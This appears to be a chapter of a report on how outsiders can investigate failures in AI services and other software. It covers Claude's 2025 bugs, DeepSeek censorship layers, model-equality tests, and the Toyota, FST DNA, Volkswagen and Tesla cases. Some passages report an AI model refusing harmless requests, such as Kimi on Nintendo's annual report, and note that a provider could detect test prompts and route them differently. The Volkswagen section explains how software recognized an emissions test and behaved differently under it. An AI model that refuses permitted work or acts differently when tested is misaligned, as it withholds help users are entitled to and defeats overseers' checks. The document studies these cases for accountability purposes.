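Someone could have read the source code for this step and found nothing wrong, because the error arose when the compiler translated it. Such errors aren't rare. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI agents to test the compiler for NVIDIA's chips. In three days, the agents found 40 programs that the compiler translated incorrectly, although some probably shared a cause. Outsiders can't read that compiler's source code either.

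Anthropic published a short program that reproduced the TPU compiler error. Outsiders with a TPU and the right compiler version could run it to confirm that the error was present, but not that it was active in Haiku 3.5 or had caused the replies people complained about. The software engineer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ quotes, noted that the program only printed its results, whereas a proper automated test would check them.

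Anthropic had been slow to find the faults. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes." Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On September 9, the company announced that it had resolved two bugs and thanked users for detailed reports, but its post-mortem on September 17 described three bugs.

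### What the right weights would have revealed

Claude's weights are private, but suppose a user had a copy, knew the full prompt and sampling settings, and had saved some replies from August. The user could send the same prompt to the copy and check whether its answers matched the saved replies.

Outputs from a released model and a deployed system often wouldn't match even if nothing was wrong. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* (Suiche, 2025) reports a test in which 1,000 identical requests to an open model produced 80 different answers, all of which agreed for the first 102 tokens. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the answers differ from that point on.

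A better method would be to run each saved reply through the private copy and record the probability it assigns to each token, given the text before it. This doesn't require the old servers, so the user could do it months after Anthropic had fixed them. Statistical tests of model services are based on similar comparisons.

| Fault | What the user would probably find |
| --- | --- |
| Misrouted requests | Small differences throughout some sessions, if the other servers ran the model differently |
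| Corrupted output | A few tokens that should almost never appear |
| Compiler error | The likeliest token missing more often than it should be |

The corrupted output would be easiest to detect, since rounding doesn't turn a nearly impossible token into a likely one. Detecting the compiler error would require more text. At 1,000 points where the private copy gives one token a 99% chance, that token should be missing about 10 times. If the fault removed it from the list 3% of the time, it would be missing about 40 times, far more than chance would explain. The user would need replies from many separate sessions, because a single session might have avoided the fault.

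None of this would identify the cause. A missing token could come from a compiler, a wrong setting or other serving code, and only Anthropic could check those.

Released weights could still have helped users test some of the rumors. One post that Suiche reproduces accused Anthropic of running heavily compressed models during the day. Compression changes all the weights slightly, so if the accusation were true, daytime replies should show small differences almost everywhere, and other replies should not. A compiler error that occasionally causes the wrong token to be selected would leave most tokens as expected at any hour. Suiche suggested that busy servers used larger batches, which can change rounding, but that gives no obvious reason for answers to be worse on average. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load." Users could have checked much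 of that statement with the weights and a few hundred saved replies, although compression and misrouting might have been hard to tell apart.

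## Rerunning a failure with open weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its main models. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore take a question that a model failed on and run it again without the company's app, system prompt, search or filters, which Claude's users couldn't do in 2025. Researchers have done much of this work on DeepSeek's refusals to discuss Chinese politics. DeepSeek may not regard these refusals as failures, because Chinese law requires AI services to "uphold the core socialist values." But outsiders can still ask whether a filter around the model blocked the answers or training taught the model to withhold them.

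### Four routes to the same model

| Route | What the investigator has removed | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's app or website | Nothing | Filters, system prompt, search, weights |
| DeepSeek's API | The app's prompt and search | Weights, and any filter on the API |
| Another company's servers | DeepSeek's filters | Weights, and the host's own settings |
| Downloaded weights | Everything outside the model | Weights |

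If a refusal disappears between one route and the next, whatever the investigator removed at that step is the most likely cause. With the downloaded weights, the investigator can also add back a system prompt or saved search results, one at a time, and see whether the refusal returns. They can't add back DeepSeek's filters because the company hasn't released them.

One layer can prevent a test of another. If a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, testing the app can't show whether the model would have refused it. If the model refuses, the test can't show whether the filter that checks its answers would have removed a bad one.

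### The filter on the website

Fortune (2025) reported in January that DeepSeek's chatbot would write paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang and then replace them with a stock message. That is already good evidence of a filter outside the model, because the model had written the answer before it disappeared.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* by decrypting the traffic between their browser and the website. In March 2025, they asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. DeepSeek's site, then running the V3 model, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. When the filter blocked an answer, the server gave "content_filter" as the reason for stopping instead of the usual "stop", often after it had sent nearly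 the whole answer. One blocked question was "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name.

The traffic also showed 36 refusals that the model itself had written. On screen, these looked much like questions the filter had stopped at the start.

The effect of search is harder to assess because DeepSeek's software determined when to search, and it may have searched more often for the most sensitive questions. Excluding questions blocked at the start, the site answered 88% of the time when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. To isolate the effect of search, someone would need to ask the same questions with search switched on and off.

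The API has a filter too. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the API to ask DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. The API rejected four prompts with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned nothing for eight. In another 72 cases, R1's visible reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but its final answer contained none of them. Training could explain this, as could an undisclosed step between the reasoning and the answer. Some answers may also have discussed the topic in other words.

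### What the weights do without it

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of R1's weights. R1 normally writes its reasoning between two markers and then answers. On sensitive questions, it often left the space between the markers empty and gave either a stock statement favorable to China or a refusal. This pattern made censored answers fairly easy to recognize.

The test covered 96 categories of sensitive topics, mostly from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. Another model wrote 30 questions for each category. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% of them in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. No DeepSeek filter was involved, so training must have produced these answers.

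The study also has 10,030 prompts that the researchers kept because R1 censored them. These can't be used to measure how often R1 censors prompts, but they are useful for comparisons. When the researchers translated them, R1 censored nearly all the Chinese versions, 81% of the Korean and 61% of the Farsi. V3, the model behind the website that Ablove and colleagues tested, censored 13% of the English prompts when the researchers reached it through Microsoft's cloud service. One of V3's refusals on the website had the same wording as one from R1's weights, including the line "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses."

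DeepSeek's refusals had at least two causes, a filter outside the model and the model's own trained behavior, and how much each contributed varied between models. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, answered questions about 1989 and Xi when a writer for Interconnected ran it locally, though the test used only one question on each subject. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves, but its official website was much stricter.

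A tester can easily run the wrong model. The full R1 is too large for an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training other companies' models on R1's output. These "distilled" models have R1 in their names, but they censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. A user who ran one on a laptop and got a frank answer might have concluded that all the censorship was in the app.

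### Two studies that disagree about R1

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, got a different result. They put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight systems, including R1 from DeepSeek and R1 from Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and measured how far each system's answers differed from the others'. Of the two R1 versions, only DeepSeek's stood out. On 100 questions about US politics, the two were nearly indistinguishable.

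On its own, this would suggest that the censorship was outside the weights. But if the model censors every question in two-thirds of sensitive categories, the censorship should also have been obvious on Amazon's servers. The two studies used different questions and scoring, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Amazon's software may also format the input differently. R1 skips the reasoning step when it gives a censored answer, so a small change at the start of its output could affect whether it censors. Or Amazon may have been running something other than the weights DeepSeek released.

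A model run by the same company can refuse or answer the same question depending on how the request reaches it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 questions sent directly to Moonshot's API but answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot through an intermediary. Six of the refused questions were about Nintendo's annual report, which contains nothing politically sensitive.

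DeepSeek's newer models still show the pattern. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving well-founded criticisms of China. The drop doesn't show which layer caused it. *InfoOps Bench* could partly identify the layer responsible for Moonshot's Kimi K3 refusals, because the API returned a filter error for 55 of 200 China-related prompts.

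### The same question, a different answer

Even with the right weights, an investigator may not get the same answer twice. A setting called temperature controls how often the serving software picks less likely tokens. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, because computers round numbers as they add them.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the results of the long sums inside a neural network.

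Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order of addition depends on the size of the server's batch of requests. With a large batch, each core of the chip can work out whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the parts. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so other people's requests can affect the answer to yours. The company found that the same batch always gives the same numbers when an LLM generates text, which rules out the explanation many engineers give, that the cores finish in a random order.

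The 80 different answers that Suiche described came from the company's own test, in which it asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. The answers first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." When the company used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

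LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar mode to SGLang, a widely used serving program. Investigators can use this mode to repeat their own runs exactly, but they can't recreate an answer from a company's server that used the ordinary method unless someone recorded how the server batched the requests.

### How many clean runs are enough

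If "New York City" had been the failure, a single rerun would have missed it 99.2% of the time. More generally, if a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To bring this down to 5%, an investigator needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

where the approximation works well for small $p$.

| Failure rate per run | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
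| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

After 299 clean runs, an investigator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% under the conditions tested. The reported failure may be much rarer than that, because a popular chatbot has millions of conversations a day and people share the strangest ones. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million clean runs.

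The runs also have to be independent. At temperature 0 with fixed-order software, all 299 runs produce the same output and count as only one. The investigator should use a new random seed for each run and keep the original temperature, because temperature changes $p$. Qiu and colleagues set the temperature to 1.3 for R1, as DeepSeek's API documentation recommended for conversation, while Naseh and colleagues used the recommended 0.6 for the distilled models.

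On DeepSeek's website, the filter that checked questions blocked the same ones in all five runs, but the filters that checked answers were much less consistent because the answers varied. Across the five Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested, only 29 of the 349 questions that lost an answer to these filters lost it in every run. If a filter removes the answer to a question 20% of the time, it will remove none in five runs about a third of the time, so the count of 88 blocked questions is probably too low.

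A rerun that reproduces the failure is much more informative than one that doesn't. If the downloaded weights produce even one censored answer, the model can censor without a filter. But a filter may still have caused the censorship in a particular user's screenshot.

### Hashes, builds and signatures

All of these reruns assume that the investigator's copy matches what the company was running. The probability that it does is $m$ in the earlier odds calculation. One part of this, whether the files are the same, is easy to check with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. A common type is SHA-256, which is 64 characters long. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people whose hashes match can be confident that they have the same file.

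Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, so two copies of a model can have different hashes and still behave the same. But a company can publish a hash without publishing the file. X, for instance, could publish the hash of the ranking weights it withholds, and an auditor who later saw the weights could check that nobody had replaced them.

Source code needs another step, because computers usually run a compiled program whose hash doesn't show which source it came from. A reproducible build provides that link, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Developers have to set this up carefully, since compilers often insert the time or a folder name into the program. Weights have no practical equivalent, because outsiders would have to repeat the training with the same data, at enormous cost,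 and rounding differences would probably change the result.

If outsiders can't rebuild a program, they can look for a signed record of its origin. The record gives the file's hash and the version of the source it was built from, and the service that compiled the program signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the record has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the record is true, so readers still have to trust the service.

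None of these methods shows what a company's servers were running on the day of a failure. To show that, the company would need to keep a dated, signed log of the hashes of the code, prompt and weights on each server, and outsiders would need some assurance that the log was complete.

### Testing a model on someone else's server

Users can't compute the hash of a model they only reach through an API, but they can compare its answers with those of the released weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. In simplified form, the test statistic is

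$$D = S_{\text{ref,ref}} + S_{\text{api,api}} - 2S_{\text{ref,api}}$$

where each $S$ is the average similarity of pairs of answers, either both from the same source or one from each. Suppose two answers from the reference weights agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service agree at 14, and one from each agree at 10. Then $D$ is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ should be close to zero.

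To find out whether 6 is too large to be chance, the user can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, divide them into two groups at random and recalculate $D$. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the test flags the service.

In simulations, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock had the most services flagged. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as an entirely different model would have.

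A flag doesn't reveal the reason for the difference, and passing doesn't prove that the models are identical. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used compression. (Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the work before its release.)

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider substituted a compressed version of a smaller model, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time. The detection rate was usually about 5%, roughly the rate at which the test would flag an honest provider by chance. The test could also flag an honest provider whose serving software differed from the tester's.

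Later tests use more information from the reference model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method from the same year in which the tester takes one answer from the service and about 100 from the reference weights, then ranks them all by the probability the reference model assigns to their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so answers that keep landing near one end show that something is different. *DiFR*'s own method requires the service to use a random seed that the tester knows. The tester can then predict which token the service should draw at each step, which removes most of the randomness from the comparison.

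*AgentProv* (2026) applies the 2024 approach to agents by recording which tool the model chooses in a set of standard situations. If the reference model searches the web 70% of the time and reads a file 30% of the time, while the service does each half the time, the squared distance between them is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. This comparison could reveal a substitution that matters to agents, but not a change that affects only the text.

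These tests examine the current service, so a user who starts testing after a failure may be too late. A provider could also recognize the test prompts and send them to the proper model. With closed models such as Claude, outsiders can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. A developer who had collected a few hundred answers from Claude each week before August 2025 could have checked whether its output had changed, without knowing anything about compilers.

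The same approach could help resolve the disagreement about R1. An outsider could ask both the Bedrock version and the downloaded weights the same ordinary questions and questions about China, with the same settings and input format. If the answers differed on everything, Amazon's copy or its serving software would probably be the reason. If they differed only on China, Amazon might be running a version that someone had retrained on those subjects, or adding instructions about them. If they didn't differ at all, the disagreement would have to come from how the two studies chose their questions, formatted them or scored the answers.

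## What courts, investigators and evaluators find in unreleased code

Comparing a service's answers with those of a reference copy can show that something on the company's servers is different, but not what. Identifying the difference requires examining the company's own code and records, which a court can sometimes make the company hand over. Most of the best-documented examples are not about AI. Toyota's throttle control, New York's Forensic Statistical Tool and Volkswagen's engine software all followed rules written by people, so a reviewer could in principle trace every step, but experts who had read the same code still disagreed about what it had done. Tesla's Autopilot uses neural networks, but in a trial over one of its crashes, the most useful evidence was a log.

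### Toyota's throttle and a crash in Oklahoma

In 2007, Jean Bookout, a 76-year-old driver, left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Toyota Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that she was seriously injured and her passenger died. Bookout and the passenger's family sued Toyota, blaming the software that reads the accelerator pedal and sets how far the throttle opens.

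NASA had already studied that software for the US road safety regulator. Its report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), describes how engineers ran automated checks on the source code, used a tool called SPIN to explore the program's logic, built mathematical models of its algorithms and exposed cars to electrical interference. They also sorted drivers' complaints and found that complaints about all manufacturers rose right after media coverage of Toyota. The number of complaints was therefore a poor guide to the number of faults.

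NASA found no evidence that faulty electronics had caused large unintended accelerations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The government identified only sticking and trapped pedals as causes. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a safety consultancy, complained that outsiders could hardly tell how NASA had reached its conclusions.

Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (the programs inside devices such as cars and pacemakers), then reviewed the code on behalf of people suing Toyota. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr describes leading a team of seven engineers starting in January 2012. Barr's trial slides, *Bookout v. Toyota*, describe what the team had seen that NASA hadn't.

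| | NASA, 2011 | Barr, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working for | The regulator | Lawyers suing Toyota |
| Code for the main processor | Yes | Yes, for about 18 months in a secure room |
| Code for the chip that monitors it | No | Yes |
| Peak use of the stack, a block of working memory | 41%, as Toyota reported | 94%, by the team's own analysis |
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Present, as NASA was told | Absent |
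| Conclusion | No evidence of an electronic cause | Software probably caused this crash |

The information about NASA's access comes from the slides of Barr, a paid witness for one side. If it is right, the two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because NASA was looking for a way for a single corrupted piece of memory to open the throttle without triggering any safeguards, and it thought some safeguards existed that didn't.

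The difference in the stack figures matters because the stack had only 4,096 bytes, so at 94% it had about 250 bytes to spare. Barr's figure also left out recursion, in which a function calls itself and can use more memory each time. An overflow could overwrite the neighboring memory, where the operating system kept the data it used to run its tasks.

The program had 24 tasks, all of which were supposed to keep running. One of them, called Task X in the court record, calculated how far to open the throttle. It also contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described, so they would stop working if the task stopped. A separate task would keep driving the throttle motor according to the last command. In a vehicle test with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the failure of a task caused the car to accelerate past 90 mph, and no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds. Across the tests,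 15 of the 24 tasks stopped at least once without the failure being detected.

### Why the defects didn't settle the crash

Barr's team established that the code had the defects and that the death of Task X could hold a throttle open. But the tests examined what happened after a task died. They didn't show how often a software bug would kill a task on the road, or that a bug had done so in Bookout's car.

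The theory depends partly on how Bookout used the brakes. The monitoring chip had a fail-safe that would normally cut the engine's power if the driver started braking after Task X had died. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task died, even lightly, the fail-safe acted only once the driver completely released the pedal. So the theory is strongest if Bookout was braking when the task died and never completely released the pedal. Barr argued that this was plausible because many people who pump the brakes don't let the pedal all the way up. He added that the fail-safe wasn't fully reliable.

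The car kept no record that could confirm any of this, because restarting it cleared the fault and Toyota's software didn't log such errors. Barr acknowledged in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. His conclusion that Task X had "more likely than not" died therefore relied on ruling out other causes. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and a witness described an alert driver using the brakes.

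Koopman (2014), another expert for the plaintiffs, cited 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open during braking. This kind of evidence was more informative about the crash than the code was, because it came from that particular crash. Every 2005 Camry with the same software had the same defects, including the many that never sped out of control, so finding them did little to distinguish a software failure from a driver pressing the wrong pedal. The skid marks were still open to dispute, because a driver with a foot on the wrong pedal might also pull the parking brake. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant complained that the trial had confused the parking brake with the regular brakes and never drew clear conclusions from the crash recorder.

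The jury found against Toyota on October 24, 2013 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). A civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not, so its verdict can leave a good deal of doubt about the mechanism. A critic in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) reviewed the trial materials and argued that the Task X conclusion didn't withstand technical scrutiny. He disclosed that carmakers had since hired his company, so both sides of this argument have financial interests.

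### The DNA program that dropped data

New York City's crime lab wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret mixtures of DNA from two or three people. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the lab used it in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years. FST computes a likelihood ratio,

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_p)}{P(E \mid H_d)}$$

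where $E$ is the DNA result, $H_p$ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and $H_d$ is the hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favor. The program calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies them together.

ProPublica reported that the state's DNA subcommittee approved FST in 2010 without seeing its source code. Soon after the lab began using it the following spring, the program produced a negative ratio, which is mathematically impossible. *People v Burrus* (Chun 2023), a ruling in a New York murder case, explains that a programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words from a line of code. The lab restored the line and added a safeguard that made the program ignore a locus if the population frequencies of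 the variants, or alleles, observed there added up to a total that reached 0.97 in any of four population groups.

Dropping a locus can help or hurt a suspect. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 50, and the last gives 0.1 because the suspect's DNA fits it badly. The full calculation gives 5, which the lab called "limited" support for the suspect's involvement. Dropping the last locus raises the ratio to 50, or "moderate" support, which hurts the suspect. If the last locus had given 4 instead, the full ratio would have been 200, or "strong" support, and dropping the locus would have helped the suspect.

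The lab didn't mention the new step in its publications, and the program didn't show users when it had dropped a locus. A defense team built its own version of FST, which matched the lab's results in many cases but not in others. In an account published by CSAFE, a forensic statistics center, a lawyer says the team checked its own code and couldn't find the reason. Either an undisclosed step or a bug in the team's version would produce this sort of mismatch.

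In 2016, a federal judge ordered the lab to give the code to the defense in a gun case. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defense, reviewed it, and he and other defense experts found the locus-dropping step. The judge made the code public in 2017. Both sides now agree on what the step does. Buckleton and Curran (2020) describe the same rule in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, although both later testified for the prosecution in Burrus's case.

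### How much the missing data mattered

In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran an ablation on the released program, switching the step on and off. They used the lab's own validation samples, whose contributors were known. The step dropped data in 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%).

The step had a much smaller effect on the final answers. For people who had contributed, the lab's verbal category, such as "moderate" or "strong," changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons. Three of these people went from included to excluded, and one went from excluded to included. Matthews and colleagues then compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. In these 28,000 comparisons, FST wrongly pointed toward 23 people with the step on and 23 with it off.

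The 23 comparisons were not all the same ones in both runs. With the step on, five new comparisons wrongly pointed toward someone, including one that had been exactly neutral, and five others no longer did. An innocent person in the first group would be worse off with the step on, even though the total was unchanged.

Matthews and colleagues conclude from the ratios that the step skewed results for non-contributors toward false inclusion. In their table of verbal categories, however, 73 of the 116 changes for non-contributors were toward exclusion and 43 were toward inclusion. Both findings can be true, because 99% of the results were in the strongest category of exclusion, where a ratio can rise a long way without changing category. But given the table, it is hard to say that the step generally turned innocent people into suspects. The researchers also had an interest in the dispute, since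 they included Adams and one of Burrus's lawyers.

Gasston and colleagues (2020), in *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool*, built a near copy of the model and found that dropping a locus could help or hurt a suspect, depending on the sample. It usually favored suspects with rare alleles and often hurt those with common ones. Sharing a rare allele with a crime scene sample is strong evidence against a suspect, and dropping the locus discards that evidence.

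The lab called Adams's criticisms stylistic. One of its officials swore in 2017 that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so didn't need the state's approval. The lab had run a performance check that included 1,246 non-contributors, but it had not done a full new validation. At the Burrus hearing, prosecution witnesses said that comments in the code explained the step plainly. One had heard from a developer that a description of the step had dropped out of the published paper during editing.

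The lab's claim that the step wasn't hidden in the code is fair, but defendants couldn't read the code's comments until 2016. Its claim about methodology is harder to accept, since the program had stopped using some of the data in almost a quarter of the lab's own test mixtures.

Judges have also differed on whether to admit FST results. In *People v. Thompson*, a 2019 opinion on three gun cases in Manhattan, one judge explained why he had excluded them, while acknowledging that the overwhelming majority of the state's trial judges disagreed. Chun admitted them in 2023 and let jurors decide how much the dropped data mattered. Appeal courts have asked whether the conviction would have stood without FST, which resembles asking whether a piece of code was decisive. In *People v. Huggins* (2025), prosecutors conceded an error over the FST evidence, but New York's Appellate Division, First Department,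 upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

FST is easier to investigate than Toyota's throttle because its inputs survive. An expert who has a defendant's original DNA data can run the program with and without the step and see whether the answer changes. No such experiment can recover what was in the Camry's memory in 2007. The remaining uncertainty is about the earlier version of FST, which Matthews and colleagues had to imitate by switching the step off in a later version.

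### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), found the mechanism behind this by analyzing firmware, the software stored in a car's engine computer. They worked without the source code, much as the Reddit user later did when analyzing Claude Code.

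An official emissions test follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so the distance a car has covered at each moment is predictable. The firmware contained upper and lower limits for that distance and kept the car on its cleaner settings as long as it stayed between them. Suppose a car in a test should have covered between 3 and 4 kilometers after ten minutes. A car that had covered 8 could not be in that test, so the software would switch to its ordinary road settings, which controlled emissions less strictly.

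To connect the code to the pollution, the researchers had to trace the result of this check to the parts of the program that controlled emissions. They also needed the car's parameters, because carmakers activate the code by entering specific ones, according to UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked. The same routine could therefore be present but inactive in another car, and a reviewer who read the code without the parameters couldn't tell whether it was active.

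This evidence is stronger than the list of defects in Toyota's code because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for engine software to detect an official test schedule. In the earlier odds calculation, $a$ is low, so finding the feature greatly raises the probability of the claim. An investigator can also test the mechanism directly by running a car through the official schedule on rollers, then repeating the run with enough extra distance to exceed the check's limits. If emissions rise only in the second run, the check is probably responsible.

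### What Tesla's crash log added

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone and had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

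Autopilot's code could show how it was designed to respond to an obstacle, but not what the cameras had picked up that evening, whether the system had issued a warning, or where the driver's foot had been. The car had recorded much of this. Shortly after the crash, it sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find the data, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it is stored, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them.

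In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

The recovered data showed what the system had been doing in the moments before impact, which nobody could determine for the Camry. A log can show that a warning came late or not at all, but not whether an earlier one would have made the driver look up. Jurors had to rely on judgment and expert testimony to decide that.

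### Who can obtain this kind of access to AI systems

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon give people harmed by software a stronger right to evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Under Article 9, someone who has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

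The directive also lets a court presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. This presumption would have helped the plaintiffs in a case like Bookout's, but it also lets a court award compensation while the mechanism remains unknown. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not help a subscriber whose only complaint was that a programming assistant had become worse.

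Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The public has no general right to read these reports. The Act reserves the term "serious incident" for grave events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A month of forgetful answers from Claude Code would not normally qualify.

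Some AI companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

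These evaluators could in principle check a post-mortem against the logs behind it, although METR's reports so far have covered the risks of misbehaving models and the pace of AI research, not complaints from users. Redaction can also leave readers with little to check. When METR assessed in November how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's estimate but had to trust METR about much of the evidence behind it.

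## What artifact evaluation shows about checking by code

Computer scientists rely less on this kind of trust because they have been running the code behind each other's claims for more than a decade, a practice called artifact evaluation. After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can submit their code and data, and a committee of volunteers tries to run them. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice began at a software engineering conference in 2011 and is now standard at the field's major conferences. The record of these evaluations gives some idea of what a company's post-mortem could establish if the company released code with it.

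### What the badges certify

A committee member usually evaluates one to three artifacts, following the authors' instructions for running them and comparing the output with the paper. The process is meant to be cooperative. The organizers of POPL, a programming languages conference, wrote for the 2021 meeting that their committee "targets a 100% acceptance rate."

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines the badges that papers display when they pass artifact evaluation. Each badge is relevant to one of the four questions about suspect code, though none was designed for investigating failures.

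| Badge | What it means | Question it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | The authors put their material in a public archive | Present: anyone can look for the suspect code |
| Functional | The material is documented, complete and consistent with the paper, and it runs | Reachable: anyone can feed it an input and trace what happens |
| Reusable | It is also good enough for others to build on | Decisive, indirectly: others can more easily remove a part and rerun it |
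| Results Reproduced | Another team got the main results using the authors' material | Active, but only in the rerun |
| Results Replicated | Another team got them using material it developed independently | Decisive, in part: a quirk of the original code probably didn't produce the result |

(As ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, the society swapped the last two terms that year. On a badge from before mid-May 2020, "replicated" means what "reproduced" means now.)

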